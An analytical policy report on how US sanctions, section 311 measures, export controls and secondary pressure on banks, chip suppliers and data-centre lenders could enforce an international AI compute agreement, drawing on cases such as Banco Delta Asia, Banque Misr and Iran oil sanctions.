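Officials don't need legal authority or particular evidence to send a warning letter or visit a bank. When the United States began a new pressure campaign against Iran in August 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that every country had "a defined timeline" for shutting down the activities Washington had identified. A week later, *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, noted that few new sanctions had followed and that the government seemed to be relying mainly on the threat of them.

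A warning letter from the Treasury is easy to withdraw, and it helps build a later case. Several harsher penalties apply only if a bank acted knowingly, and a bank that has received a letter can hardly claim ignorance. But the violator may hear of the warning and move its payments to another bank.

The next step is to restrict the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States. The law firm Cleary explains that under Executive Order 13902, a 2020 order on Iran, OFAC may restrict a foreign bank's accounts if the bank knowingly handles a significant transaction for someone sanctioned under the order. OFAC can do this as soon as it has the evidence. It can also leave the account open but impose conditions, such as a ban on trade finance. A New York bank may close the account anyway to reduce its own risk.

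These restrictions can be fairly easy to reverse. OFAC cut off Elaf Islamic Bank, an Iraqi bank, in July 2012 for dealing with Iran and restored its access ten months later, once the bank had reduced those dealings.

### Section 311 and Banco Delta Asia

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, has a separate power under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. FinCEN can use it without a declared emergency or an executive order. It must find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that a foreign bank, a country, a class of transactions or a type of account is "of primary money laundering concern". This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and part of the evidence can stay secret.

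FinCEN then chooses among five "special measures". The first four make American banks keep or report more information. The fifth bans correspondent accounts for the target or sets conditions on them, and FinCEN normally has to propose it as a rule and invite public comments before it takes effect.

The final rule can matter little, as the best-known case shows. In September 2005 FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau that it accused of helping North Korea launder money. Customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took control of the bank and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Banks elsewhere began closing North Korean accounts, although the proposal did not require them to.

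The United States then found the effect hard to reverse. North Korea refused to resume nuclear talks until it got the money back, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon. Washington agreed in March 2007 to release the money, but FinCEN made the rule final that same month, and no commercial bank wanted to handle the transfer. The money moved only in June, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed it to Russia's central bank, which sent it on to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East. FinCEN did not repeal the rule until 2020.

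A violator of an AI agreement might offer to shut down its data centre in return for its frozen money, but the offer would be worth little if no bank would make the payment. Planners should therefore find a willing bank and get written assurances from the Treasury before they impose the penalty.

### Banque Misr's branches in the Emirates

On August 28, 2026, FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against the five UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) reports that 103 suspected Iranian front companies moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. About $520 million of this moved in the last 12 months of that period, so the monthly average had fallen from roughly $71 million to $43 million before the proposal.

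The document names three of the bank's customers, whose payments add up to about $62 million, or 3.4% of the total. Outsiders cannot check the rest. OFAC blacklisted one of the three, Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, in July 2026, a year after the payments that FinCEN describes. FinCEN did not have to show that the bank knew whom it was serving.

The proposed rule had three parts:

- American financial institutions could not hold correspondent accounts for the branches, which had three.
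- They would have to take reasonable steps to refuse payments involving the branches that arrived through another foreign bank's account.
- They would have to warn any foreign bank that they believed was serving the branches. A bank that kept passing payments along could lose its own account.

The second and third parts stop a bank that loses its own New York accounts from using another bank's. Even so, the branches could have continued legitimate business in other currencies, as long as no American institution took part.

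FinCEN also kept the target small. The branches had about $6 billion in assets, and the proposal expressly excluded the head office in Cairo and all branches in other countries. Threatening all of Banque Misr, and with it much of Egypt's trade, would have been less credible.

Two days after the proposal, the Central Bank of the UAE and the Central Bank of Egypt assured customers in a *Joint statement* that the branches were operating as usual. The Emirati central bank also opened an urgent review. On September 22, 25 days after the proposal and before the public comment period closed on October 1, Banque Misr announced a preliminary agreement to hand the branches to the National Bank of Egypt, another state-owned bank. Emarat Al Youm's *البنك الأهلي المصري يستحوذ على فروع بنك مصر في الإمارات* (2026) reported that the Emirati central bank had given preliminary approval.

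As of mid-November, the sale was still planned, not completed, according to *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat* (Njiraini, 2026). There was no sign of a final rule by December 2, when the Treasury proposed the same measure against the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited.

Banque Misr gave a different reason for leaving, saying that it and National Bank of Egypt were reassessing their foreign operations as international markets changed (Ata 2026, *Banque Misr's UAE branches are set to move to National Bank of Egypt*). An analyst Njiraini interviewed also thought the deal could be a commercial decision. But the timing makes the American threat a much more likely cause.

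It is less clear whether the sale will stop the Iranian payments. The proposed rule covers branches of Banque Misr, so as drafted it would stop applying to them under a new owner. If the suspected front companies keep their accounts, FinCEN will have to make a new finding. The owner of a sanctioned data centre could similarly try to avoid the sanctions by selling it to a sister company, so an order on AI should cover successors as well as named owners.

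### How long section 311 takes

FinCEN is slow to issue final rules. It published *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Al-Huda Bank*, which concerned a bank in Iraq, in January 2024 and the final rule in July, about five months later. The rule against Banco Delta Asia took 18 months. The rule against FBME Bank, which did most of its business in Cyprus, took about 20 months, from July 2014 to the publication of *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* in March 2016. A federal court had blocked an earlier version of the FBME rule, partly because FinCEN had not shown the bank enough of the unclassified evidence.

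The delay often makes little difference to the target. *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that many banks facing section 311 closed before FinCEN finished its rule. This suits an AI agreement with a short deadline, but a bank can fail before anyone has tested the evidence against it. The measures can also last for decades. FinCEN closed American accounts to the Commercial Bank of Syria in 2006 and did not grant an exception until May 2025 (FinCEN, 2025).

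Section 311 can also reach a class of transactions, as in FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Transactions Involving Ten Mexican Gambling Establishments* (2025). A similar finding might cover payments to a list of chip brokers, whichever banks the brokers used.

### Sectors and blacklists

Executive Order 13902 also lets the Treasury name whole sectors of Iran's economy. In August 2026 the Treasury added technology, digital assets, gold, aviation and shipping. OFAC can now blacklist anyone it determines is operating in these sectors, wherever they are. According to Orrick, OFAC doesn't have to connect the person to any separately sanctioned activity. This greatly reduces the evidence it needs.

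The determination takes effect at once, but it freezes no assets until OFAC picks targets. Orrick thinks its main purpose is to warn foreign companies which sectors come next. The Treasury can withdraw a determination just as quickly, though companies that have left may not return. Determinations are often vague. Cleary points out that OFAC has not defined "operating" in the new sectors, and that its guidance elsewhere has covered production, sales, financing and procurement. If the definition for AI were that broad, suppliers might stop serving a country's hospitals and universities as well as its forbidden data centre.

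Blacklisting a target means imposing blocking sanctions, which freeze everything it owns under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it. The freeze also covers any company in which blacklisted owners hold at least 50%, which makes it harder to hide a data centre in a subsidiary. OFAC needs only reason to believe that the target meets the order's criteria, and courts seldom overrule it. OFAC gives no advance notice, because the target would move its money. In the United Bank Limited case, the proposed rule on the branches had to go through 30 days of comments, but The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's UBL* reported that OFAC's sanctions on one of the bank's employees took effect immediately.

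OFAC can remove a name from its sanctions list in a day, but it can also misjudge how much the world depends on a company. In April 2018 it blacklisted Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer. World aluminium prices rose by about 30% in two weeks, and OFAC repeatedly extended the time customers had to wind down their contracts. It removed Rusal from the list in January 2019, after the company's main owner gave up control. Blacklisting a large cloud provider or a maker of chip components could cause similar trouble, including for members of the AI agreement.

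### Fines and prosecution

The government can also punish a foreign bank for causing an American bank to break the law. OFAC used this ground in its civil case against Adani. Criminal prosecutors, unlike OFAC, must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the bank acted wilfully.

The largest case involved the French bank BNP Paribas. Between 2004 and 2012 it moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, often leaving the clients' names out of payment messages to hide them from New York banks. In 2014 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. New York's state regulator also suspended some of its dollar clearing for a year. The authorities did not close its accounts altogether, a step that would have endangered one of Europe's biggest banks. The fine frightened other banks, but it came a decade after the first payments.

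Halkbank, which the Turkish state controls, contested the charges against it. In October 2019 prosecutors accused it of helping Iran to use about $20 billion of restricted oil money, partly through gold trades and fake food shipments. They alleged that at least $1 billion had passed through the United States. Halkbank argued that a foreign state's bank was immune from prosecution. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected its argument under the main statute on foreign immunity and sent the remaining immunity question back to a lower court, which also ruled against the bank. In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. Six years after the indictment, the bank had still not stood trial, and Turkey's president had repeatedly pressed American presidents to end the case.

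A prosecution therefore does almost nothing to stop a training run that lasts weeks or months. Its value lies in deterring other banks, and a government that owns the defendant can turn even that into a bargaining chip. Prosecution is also the least reversible option on paper. Prosecutors can drop or settle a case, but a guilty plea stays on the record and fines are rarely returned.

### Which powers already cover AI

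If Iran, Russia or North Korea broke an AI agreement, OFAC could act at once, without needing to mention the agreement. Existing orders let it blacklist foreigners who operate in the technology sectors of Iran and Russia or in North Korea's information technology industry.

No comparable order covers China or the Gulf states that host large data centres. President Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over the development of AI, advanced chips and quantum technology in China, but his order only restricts investment by Americans. It gives OFAC no power to punish a Dubai bank that finances a Chinese chip purchase. Section 311 might apply to the bank if the chips were smuggled, since American law treats the proceeds of some export-control crimes as laundered money. But because Section 311 is a money-laundering law, it would be much harder to apply to a bank that financed a forbidden training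 run on lawfully bought chips.

The president could fill most of this gap with a new order under IEEPA. Signing it could take only a day, but the order should be in force before a violation if it is to deter anyone. It might allow sanctions on anyone who knowingly supplied chips, computing time or finance to a project that the agreement's council had found in breach.

Some things would need Congress:

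- An order cannot bind a later president, who could revoke it or simply not use it. A statute could make sanctions mandatory after a finding of violation.
- IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", with an exception for items under certain export controls. A violator that published its model might claim this protection, and it isn't clear how courts would rule.
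- Congress could let FinCEN skip the comment period. It has already done so for fentanyl. In June 2025 FinCEN used that power to bar American institutions from sending money to or from three Mexican financial firms.

Tariffs on third countries have become much harder to use. In August 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

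Other laws authorize tariffs, but none fits the purpose well. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act requires an investigation, which can take 270 days, into whether imports of a particular product threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act concerns foreign practices that burden American commerce, and investigations can take a year. Section 122 of the same act is quick, but it addresses balance-of-payments problems, caps tariffs at 15%, and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. A fast tariff on a country for helping a violator would probably need a new statute. IEEPA still lets the president ban a country's goods, but few presidents would want to do that to a large trading partner.

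The times below are estimates from these cases. The estimates for account limits, sector determinations and blocking sanctions assume that an order covering AI is already in force.

| Instrument | Violator or third party it suits | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Banks and suppliers that need dollars and earn little from the violator | Days to weeks, if they believe the threat |
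| Limits on correspondent accounts | A mid-sized bank that knowingly handles the violator's payments | Days |
| Section 311 | A small bank, or a foreign branch, that front companies use | Days to weeks after the proposal; 5 to 20 months for a final rule |
| Sector determination | Many suppliers to one country at once | Immediate as a warning; weeks or months for suppliers to leave |
| Blocking sanctions | The violating company, a chip broker or the owner of a small data centre | The same day for assets under US jurisdiction |
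| Fine or prosecution | A large bank that hid payments passing through New York | Years |
| Tariffs | A middle power that exports heavily to the United States | Up to a year under existing laws |

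## Aiming at chips, rented compute and data-centre finance

The owner of a large AI cluster pays chip suppliers, builders, a power company and lenders, and often collects rent from a tenant. Sanctions planners have to work out which of these transactions a foreign bank or supplier could be pressured into refusing, and whether the refusal would come in time.

### The bill for 10,000 chips

Suppose a company in Malaysia builds a data centre with 10,000 H100s and rents all of it to a violator. The cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about 56 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of this size draws about 10 megawatts. The H100s would cost about $312 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips.

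The other figures below use round assumptions: the building costs $12 million per megawatt, networking costs a fifth as much as the chips, electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a loan covers 70% of the total at 9% interest, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. Newer chips are faster and cost more, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

| Payment | Who pays whom | Amount | Likely currency | Who could refuse |
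|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Owner pays a server maker or broker, which pays Nvidia | $312 million | Dollars | Nvidia, the server maker, the broker or their banks |
| Networking | Owner pays equipment makers | $62 million | Dollars | The equipment makers |
| Building and cooling | Owner pays contractors | $120 million | Ringgit, with some dollars or euros for imports | Foreign makers of cooling and electrical equipment |
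| Loans or bonds | Lenders pay the owner, who pays interest | $345 million, then $31 million a year | Dollars | The lenders |
| Equity | Shareholders pay the owner | $150 million | Dollars or ringgit | Foreign shareholders |
| Power | Owner pays the local utility | $7 million a year | Ringgit | The utility, if its government agrees |
| Rent | Violator pays the owner | $175 million a year | Any | The owner or its bank |

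Hardware makes up about three-quarters of the construction budget and is the easiest spending to block. The builder pays most of that money before the cluster runs. Nvidia is American, so it must comply with a US blacklisting, and Washington needs secondary sanctions only for the foreign brokers and server makers that resell Nvidia's products. Further up the supply chain, Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Each of these firms would lose far more from American penalties than it could earn from one violator.

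Electricity is at the other extreme. The sums are small, the currency is local, and the utility often belongs to the state.

### What banks already have to check

Banks that finance smuggled chips can already be violating American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, explained banks' duties in *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024). A rule called General Prohibition 10 bars anyone, of any nationality and in any country, from financing or servicing a controlled item when they know that someone has broken export law in dealing with it or is about to. Controlled items include American goods wherever they are and many foreign goods made with American software or tools.

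The rule applies even if no American person or bank takes part. Paying in dirhams, which kept some of Adani's business out of OFAC's case, would not be a defence for a bank that knowingly financed a smuggled chip. Knowledge includes being aware that smuggling is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if the bank deliberately avoided finding out.

BIS recommends that banks check customers against its lists of restricted companies and review past payments for suspicious patterns. It gives four warning signs that can be enough on their own to establish knowledge:

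- A customer refuses to say who will use the goods, what for, or who owns the company.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A company shares an address with a blacklisted one, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion.
- A payment due from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

If a bank cannot find an innocent explanation for a warning sign, it should refuse further business with those involved. BIS recommends checking payments before they go through only when they are probably linked to exports, and only against a short list of especially risky names. A new front company's first payment will therefore usually go through, and that may be enough for a smuggler buying one large batch of servers.

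None of the four signs is specific to AI chips. In May 2025 BIS issued separate guidance on chip diversion, with warning signs for data centres and cloud providers, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Releases Six-Page Guidance Statement to Financial Institutions Regarding Best Practices* (2024) found that most banks had only basic export-control checks. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* interpreted BIS's guidance to banks as significantly expanding their duties.

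*FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) introduced a keyword that banks can put in reports of suspected export evasion. After such a report, BIS may give the bank enough information to establish knowledge, after which the bank risks liability if it handles the trade. A planner could use this process to turn a bank's suspicion into a legal duty to stop.

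### What the smugglers' payments revealed

The money in recent smuggling cases was easy to trace. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Prosecutors allege that in a related scheme, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, SANDKYAN.

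In a smaller case, prosecutors allege that the owners of Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never sold any real estate, used it to buy chips and ship them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments carrying 400 older A100 chips got through, and investigators stopped two more. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The indictment includes money-laundering counts as well as export charges, so prosecutors can treat the payments themselves as crimes.

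Prosecutors described a different mismatch at ALX Solutions, a Californian exporter. Firms in Hong Kong and China paid the company, including $1 million in a single payment in January 2024, while other companies accepted the shipments, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. A bank would have needed the shipping documents as well as the payment records to spot this.

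In all three cases, money came from China or Hong Kong to a company in the United States. The smugglers put more effort into disguising the goods than the source of the money, perhaps because ordinary trade produces so many similar transfers. In its two announcements, the Justice Department did not credit a bank with spotting the transfers. In another case, which involved an attempt to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies, Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro alerted the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. Suppliers have an advantage over banks because they know what a customer is ordering.

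Suppliers can also be involved in smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men involved with a server company in San Jose with conspiring to send "billions of dollars" of AI equipment to China (The Washington Times, 2026). By October they had arrested the head of another Californian technology company over $300 million of Nvidia servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). These cases involve only smugglers who were caught, and more careful ones may hide their money better.

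The owners of American front companies may become harder to identify. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their real owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN also withdrew a plan to lower the threshold at which banks must record details of cross-border transfers (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). That matters less here, because even one AI server costs far more than the existing $3,000 threshold.

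### Rented compute

A violator can avoid smuggling chips by renting them in another country and using them over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, is meant to close this route for companies from China, other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to such companies. Owners of chips already delivered also need a licence if they later start renting to these companies on that scale. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions".

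The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

Running at half speed, 760 H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about 31 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still finish a training run that the treaty would ban. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $1.1 million, a fifth of what Adani paid for one shipload of propane, and a bank is unlikely to notice a payment of that size.

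The cloud provider knows much more, because it can see exactly how many chips a customer uses and for how long, though it may not know what model the customer is training or whether the customer is acting for someone else. BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but every reseller between the cloud provider and the real user makes this harder. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

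In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalising it. Treaty writers haven't given rented compute much attention either. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include customer checks by compute providers and only one restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement.

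The November rule wouldn't be enough to enforce an AI agreement, because it depends on where the customer comes from. A company from Britain or the United Arab Emirates could rent any number of chips for a forbidden run without triggering it.

Secondary sanctions could cover such a company. If OFAC blacklisted the violator, New York banks would have to block any rent paid in dollars. If the violator paid in ringgit instead, the United States would have to threaten the Malaysian owner and its bank. Suppose sanctions would cost the owner $400 million, most of what it spent on the cluster. If the owner could easily find another tenant, dropping the violator would lose it only the extra rent the violator was paying. If that premium were 20%, or $35 million a year, then by the formula used earlier the owner should drop the violator once the chance of punishment passed about 9%. If it had no other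 tenant, it would lose almost all the rent and the threshold would rise to around 42%, so the threat works best when AI chips are scarce and tenants are easy to replace.

Dollar leverage over rented compute works poorly against a short run, because a violator could rent 10,000 chips for 56 hours and finish before the first monthly invoice was due.

### Who needs outside capital

Companies pay for data centres with profits, bonds, loans and new shares. Large cloud companies can pay for a lot from profits but also borrow heavily. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and put a Louisiana data-centre project into a venture worth about $27 billion, owned mainly by funds run by the investment company Blue Owl. Deals like this draw on private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market.

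Once investors have bought a data-centre company's bonds, the company has the money, and sanctions can only block the next issue. Lenders to a construction project often release money in stages, so sanctions can make them stop before the building is finished. The 2014 limits on lending to large Russian firms are a possible model for restrictions on a data-centre company.

Gulf state funds can invest without borrowing. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture. A fund like this could keep a project going after its lenders left. But Gulf states earn dollars from oil and hold large investments in the West, which gives them reason to avoid a confrontation. The risk to that income and those investments would probably influence a government more than the loss of any one loan.

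Among violators, young cloud companies and small host states that borrow depend most on outside capital. An established technology company could probably finish one forbidden cluster with its own cash but might struggle to build several more. A great power can pay domestic suppliers from its budget in its own currency, so it has little need for foreign lenders. China would still need foreign currency for imported chips and equipment, although smugglers could handle some of those purchases.

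### What export controls reach

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, while financial sanctions restrict payments and other dealings. A licence rule can stop a government from buying chips with its own budget, and it covers gifts and barter as well as sales. It also makes use of suppliers' ability to recognise suspicious orders. But it does little to restrict a data centre's local construction, electricity supply or loans. Sanctions can reach all of these if the people involved need dollars. They can also target a foreign company that sells chips made without American technology, even if export law doesn't cover those chips.

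BIS and OFAC penalties also differ. A company on BIS's restricted lists may lose access to American technology, but BIS accepts that the company can keep its bank accounts. An OFAC blacklisting would also put those accounts at risk. BIS can fine foreign banks under General Prohibition 10, but a ban on buying American chips would rarely deter one, so the strongest threat to a bank still comes from the Treasury.

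Export enforcement alone can be enough of a penalty for a supplier. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Smuggling continued even though BIS, according to Fortune (2026), announced in twelve months nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China.

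The two tools are beginning to merge. BIS issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS (2026). The rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. The Commerce Department also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or place foreigners who take part in it on its restricted lists. These threats target third parties, much as secondary sanctions do, but the penalty is losing access to chips and the American market rather than to dollars.

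Both tools are less effective when Washington keeps changing what it forbids. On the day the Justice Department announced the Houston smuggling case, which included H200 chips, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government (Axios' *DOJ* (2025)). A foreign bank that had turned away Chinese chip buyers could reasonably have doubted that refusing them was worthwhile. An international agreement would need a more stable list of prohibited goods and customers.

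Export controls are the better first choice against a violator that has not yet bought its chips. Sanctions can add pressure on brokers, lenders, and owners who rent out chips they obtained legally.

### After the chips arrive

Financial sanctions lose most of their effect once a violator has installed its own chips, because it has already paid the main expense. A short training run needs almost nothing else except power, and a state can order its utility to supply that on credit.

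A longer project still needs repairs, replacement chips and perhaps more computing power. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips, mostly from hardware problems. Many such faults need only a restart, and an owner can keep spares, but a cluster without replacements will slowly shrink.

A violator's stock of chips probably won't shrink fast enough to offset improvements in methods. Suppose the violator loses 10% of its chips each year and cannot replace any. Scher and colleagues expect better methods to cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds a year. If the violator can use those methods, its remaining chips will do as much after a year as 2.7 times the original number would have done with the old methods. Blocking new chips would still keep the violator's capability from growing as fast as its rivals', but that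 capability would continue to rise.

When a violator rents its chips, somebody else can switch them off. The owner in the Malaysian example still owes $345 million after the cluster opens. Loan contracts often let lenders demand early repayment if the borrower comes under sanctions, and the lenders may be able to take over the data centre if the borrower cannot pay. The owner therefore has a strong reason to evict a violator, even one that pays its rent on time in ringgit. This pressure does not work on a violator that owns its cluster outright, because it has no landlord or lender for Washington to threaten.

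## Getting other countries to cut ties: Iran in 2012 and 2018

The United States has twice threatened to cut off foreign banks' access to their dollar accounts to stop other countries from buying Iranian oil. European governments supported the effort in 2012 but objected in 2018. Most buyers cut back or stopped both times, though that alone doesn't show whether the threats changed Iran's nuclear policy.

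### The threat to banks and the way out

Buyers paid for Iranian oil through accounts that Iran's central bank held at banks around the world. Section 1245 of the US defence authorisation act for 2012, which President Obama signed on December 31, 2011, targeted those payments. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the president to close or strictly limit the American correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly carries out a "significant financial transaction" with Iran's central bank. The rule took effect 60 days after signing for most transactions and 180 days after signing, on June 28, 2012, for oil.

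The government interpreted the law broadly in its guidance, which is reproduced in Iran Watch's *FAQs regarding Section 1245 of the National Defense Authorization Act* (2012). "Knowingly" would include cases where a bank should have known what it was handling. Barter would probably be covered if it involved a bank, and existing contracts got no general exemption. Food and medicine were exempt.

Congress worried about the price of oil, so it allowed the oil sanctions to start only if the president found that other countries produced enough for buyers to purchase less from Iran. Obama made that finding on March 30, although the White House (2012) conceded that the market had become increasingly tight.

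The law also allowed exceptions. If the secretary of state found that a country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude, that country's banks were exempt for 180 days. To renew the exception, the country had to cut again. The law set no figure, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* (2019) puts the expected cut at about 20% per period. At that rate, a country that started at 100,000 barrels a day would be buying 80,000 after one review and 41,000 after four reviews, or two years. Officials on the White House's *Background Conference Call on Presidential Determination Required Pursuant to Section 1245* said only that they judged each country separately and counted promises of future cuts as well as past ones.

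The exception covered all of a country's business with Iran's central bank, including trade unrelated to oil. It depended on how much Iranian oil the whole country bought, which no single bank could control. Governments that wanted to protect their banks therefore had to press their refiners to buy less.

Twenty countries received exceptions to the oil sanctions in 2012. Japan and ten EU members received theirs in March, and most other buyers received theirs in June, including China on the day the sanctions began. U.S. officials told reporters in March that they were "fully prepared" to go ahead even against allies such as South Korea, but because of the exceptions they did not have to cut off any large bank in the main buying countries.

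### What buyers did in 2012

Iran exported an average of 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2011 (US Energy Information Administration, *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations*, 2013). In July 2012, the first full month of the oil sanctions, exports fell to 930,000 barrels a day, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Reed's *2012 Iranian Oil Survey* (2012). By December they had risen to 1.46 million (Rhodium Group, *Iran Sanctions*). They averaged 1.1 million over the first nine months of 2013.

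Exports fell to their July low partly because tankers lost insurance. On July 1 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil and stopped its insurers from covering tankers that carried it. Those insurers covered about 95% of the world's tankers, so even Asian buyers with exceptions struggled to ship Iranian oil. Exports recovered once Japan, South Korea and India offered state guarantees and China and India accepted cover from an Iranian insurer.

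The table takes its figures for 2011 purchases from EIA's *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) and those for the 2012 cuts from Rhodium Group. The last column, based mostly on the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions*, shows what the same buyers did after their later exceptions ended in May 2019.

| Buyer | Barrels a day in 2011 | Cut in 2012 | After May 2019 |
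|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Nearly 600,000 | 78% | Almost nothing |
| China | 550,000 | 21% | Kept buying |
| India | 320,000 | 12% | No reported purchases |
| Japan | 315,000 | 40% | Stopped |
| South Korea | 250,000 | 36% | Stopped |
| Turkey | 185,000 | 18% | No reported purchases |

These figures imply that Europe accounted for roughly half of the fall in 2012, and European law banned those purchases. The threat to banks can explain at most the other half, and some of that came from the insurance ban.

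China cut its imports in the first half of the year, but they rose by 4% in the second half and by December were back where they had been a year earlier. Washington renewed China's exception anyway, which suggests that it applied a softer standard to the buyer it least wanted to confront. Officials did credit China with not "backfilling" (buying up the oil others had given up).

### Money that had to stay where it was

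In August 2012 Congress tightened the exception. From February 2013, an exempt country's banks could handle only trade between that country and Iran, and they had to keep any money they owed Iran in an account in that country. Iran could spend the money it earned from selling oil to India on Indian rice, for example, but could not move it to Germany to buy machinery.

Rhodium Group expected this rule to hurt Iran more than further cuts in export volume. Because oil prices were high, 2012 was Iran's third-best year for oil revenue in recent history, at least on paper, but the new rule limited what Iran could buy with that revenue. The rule also gave countries that bought Iranian oil a reason to cooperate, since Iran became a captive customer for their exporters.

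The balances grew because Iran sold these countries more than it wanted to buy from them. India paid Iran $6.5 billion in 2016 for oil it had bought over the previous four years. South Korean banks still reportedly held about $7 billion in 2021, and Japanese banks about $3 billion, although both countries had stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019. In September 2023 the United States agreed to release the Korean money for humanitarian purchases in return for Iran freeing several Americans. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, a Treasury official announced that the money would stay where it was for the time being, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How America became the world's Leviathan*.

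### SWIFT and Bank of Kunlun

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions used SWIFT. According to Farrell and Newman, United Against Nuclear Iran, a private campaign group led by former American diplomats, publicly accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On February 2, 2012, the Senate Banking Committee backed legislation that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March SWIFT expelled 14 Iranian banks under EU sanctions, as the EU required. Some Iranian banks could still make payments through the European Central Bank's system.

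In late 2018 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again, although this time no EU sanctions required it to. Its board wanted to avoid American penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can cut others off from financial messaging "so long as they agree". The 2018 decision suggests that such agreement isn't always necessary. European governments disagreed with the United States, but SWIFT depended too heavily on American banks to side with them.

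China, by contrast, kept paying for Iranian oil largely through one bank, even after the United States sanctioned it. On July 31, 2012, the Treasury barred Bank of Kunlun, an affiliate of the state oil company CNPC, from holding correspondent accounts in the United States because it had served sanctioned Iranian banks. Kunlun then had little dollar business left to lose, and China's biggest banks could stay out of the trade and keep their own dollar accounts.

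American pressure still had some effect on Kunlun. As sanctions returned in late 2018, the bank reportedly restricted Iran's ability to convert money into dollars and other hard currencies. Its parent group, CNPC, had far more to lose than the bank did, and it also withdrew from a large Iranian gas project, perhaps for the same reason.

### The 2018 withdrawal

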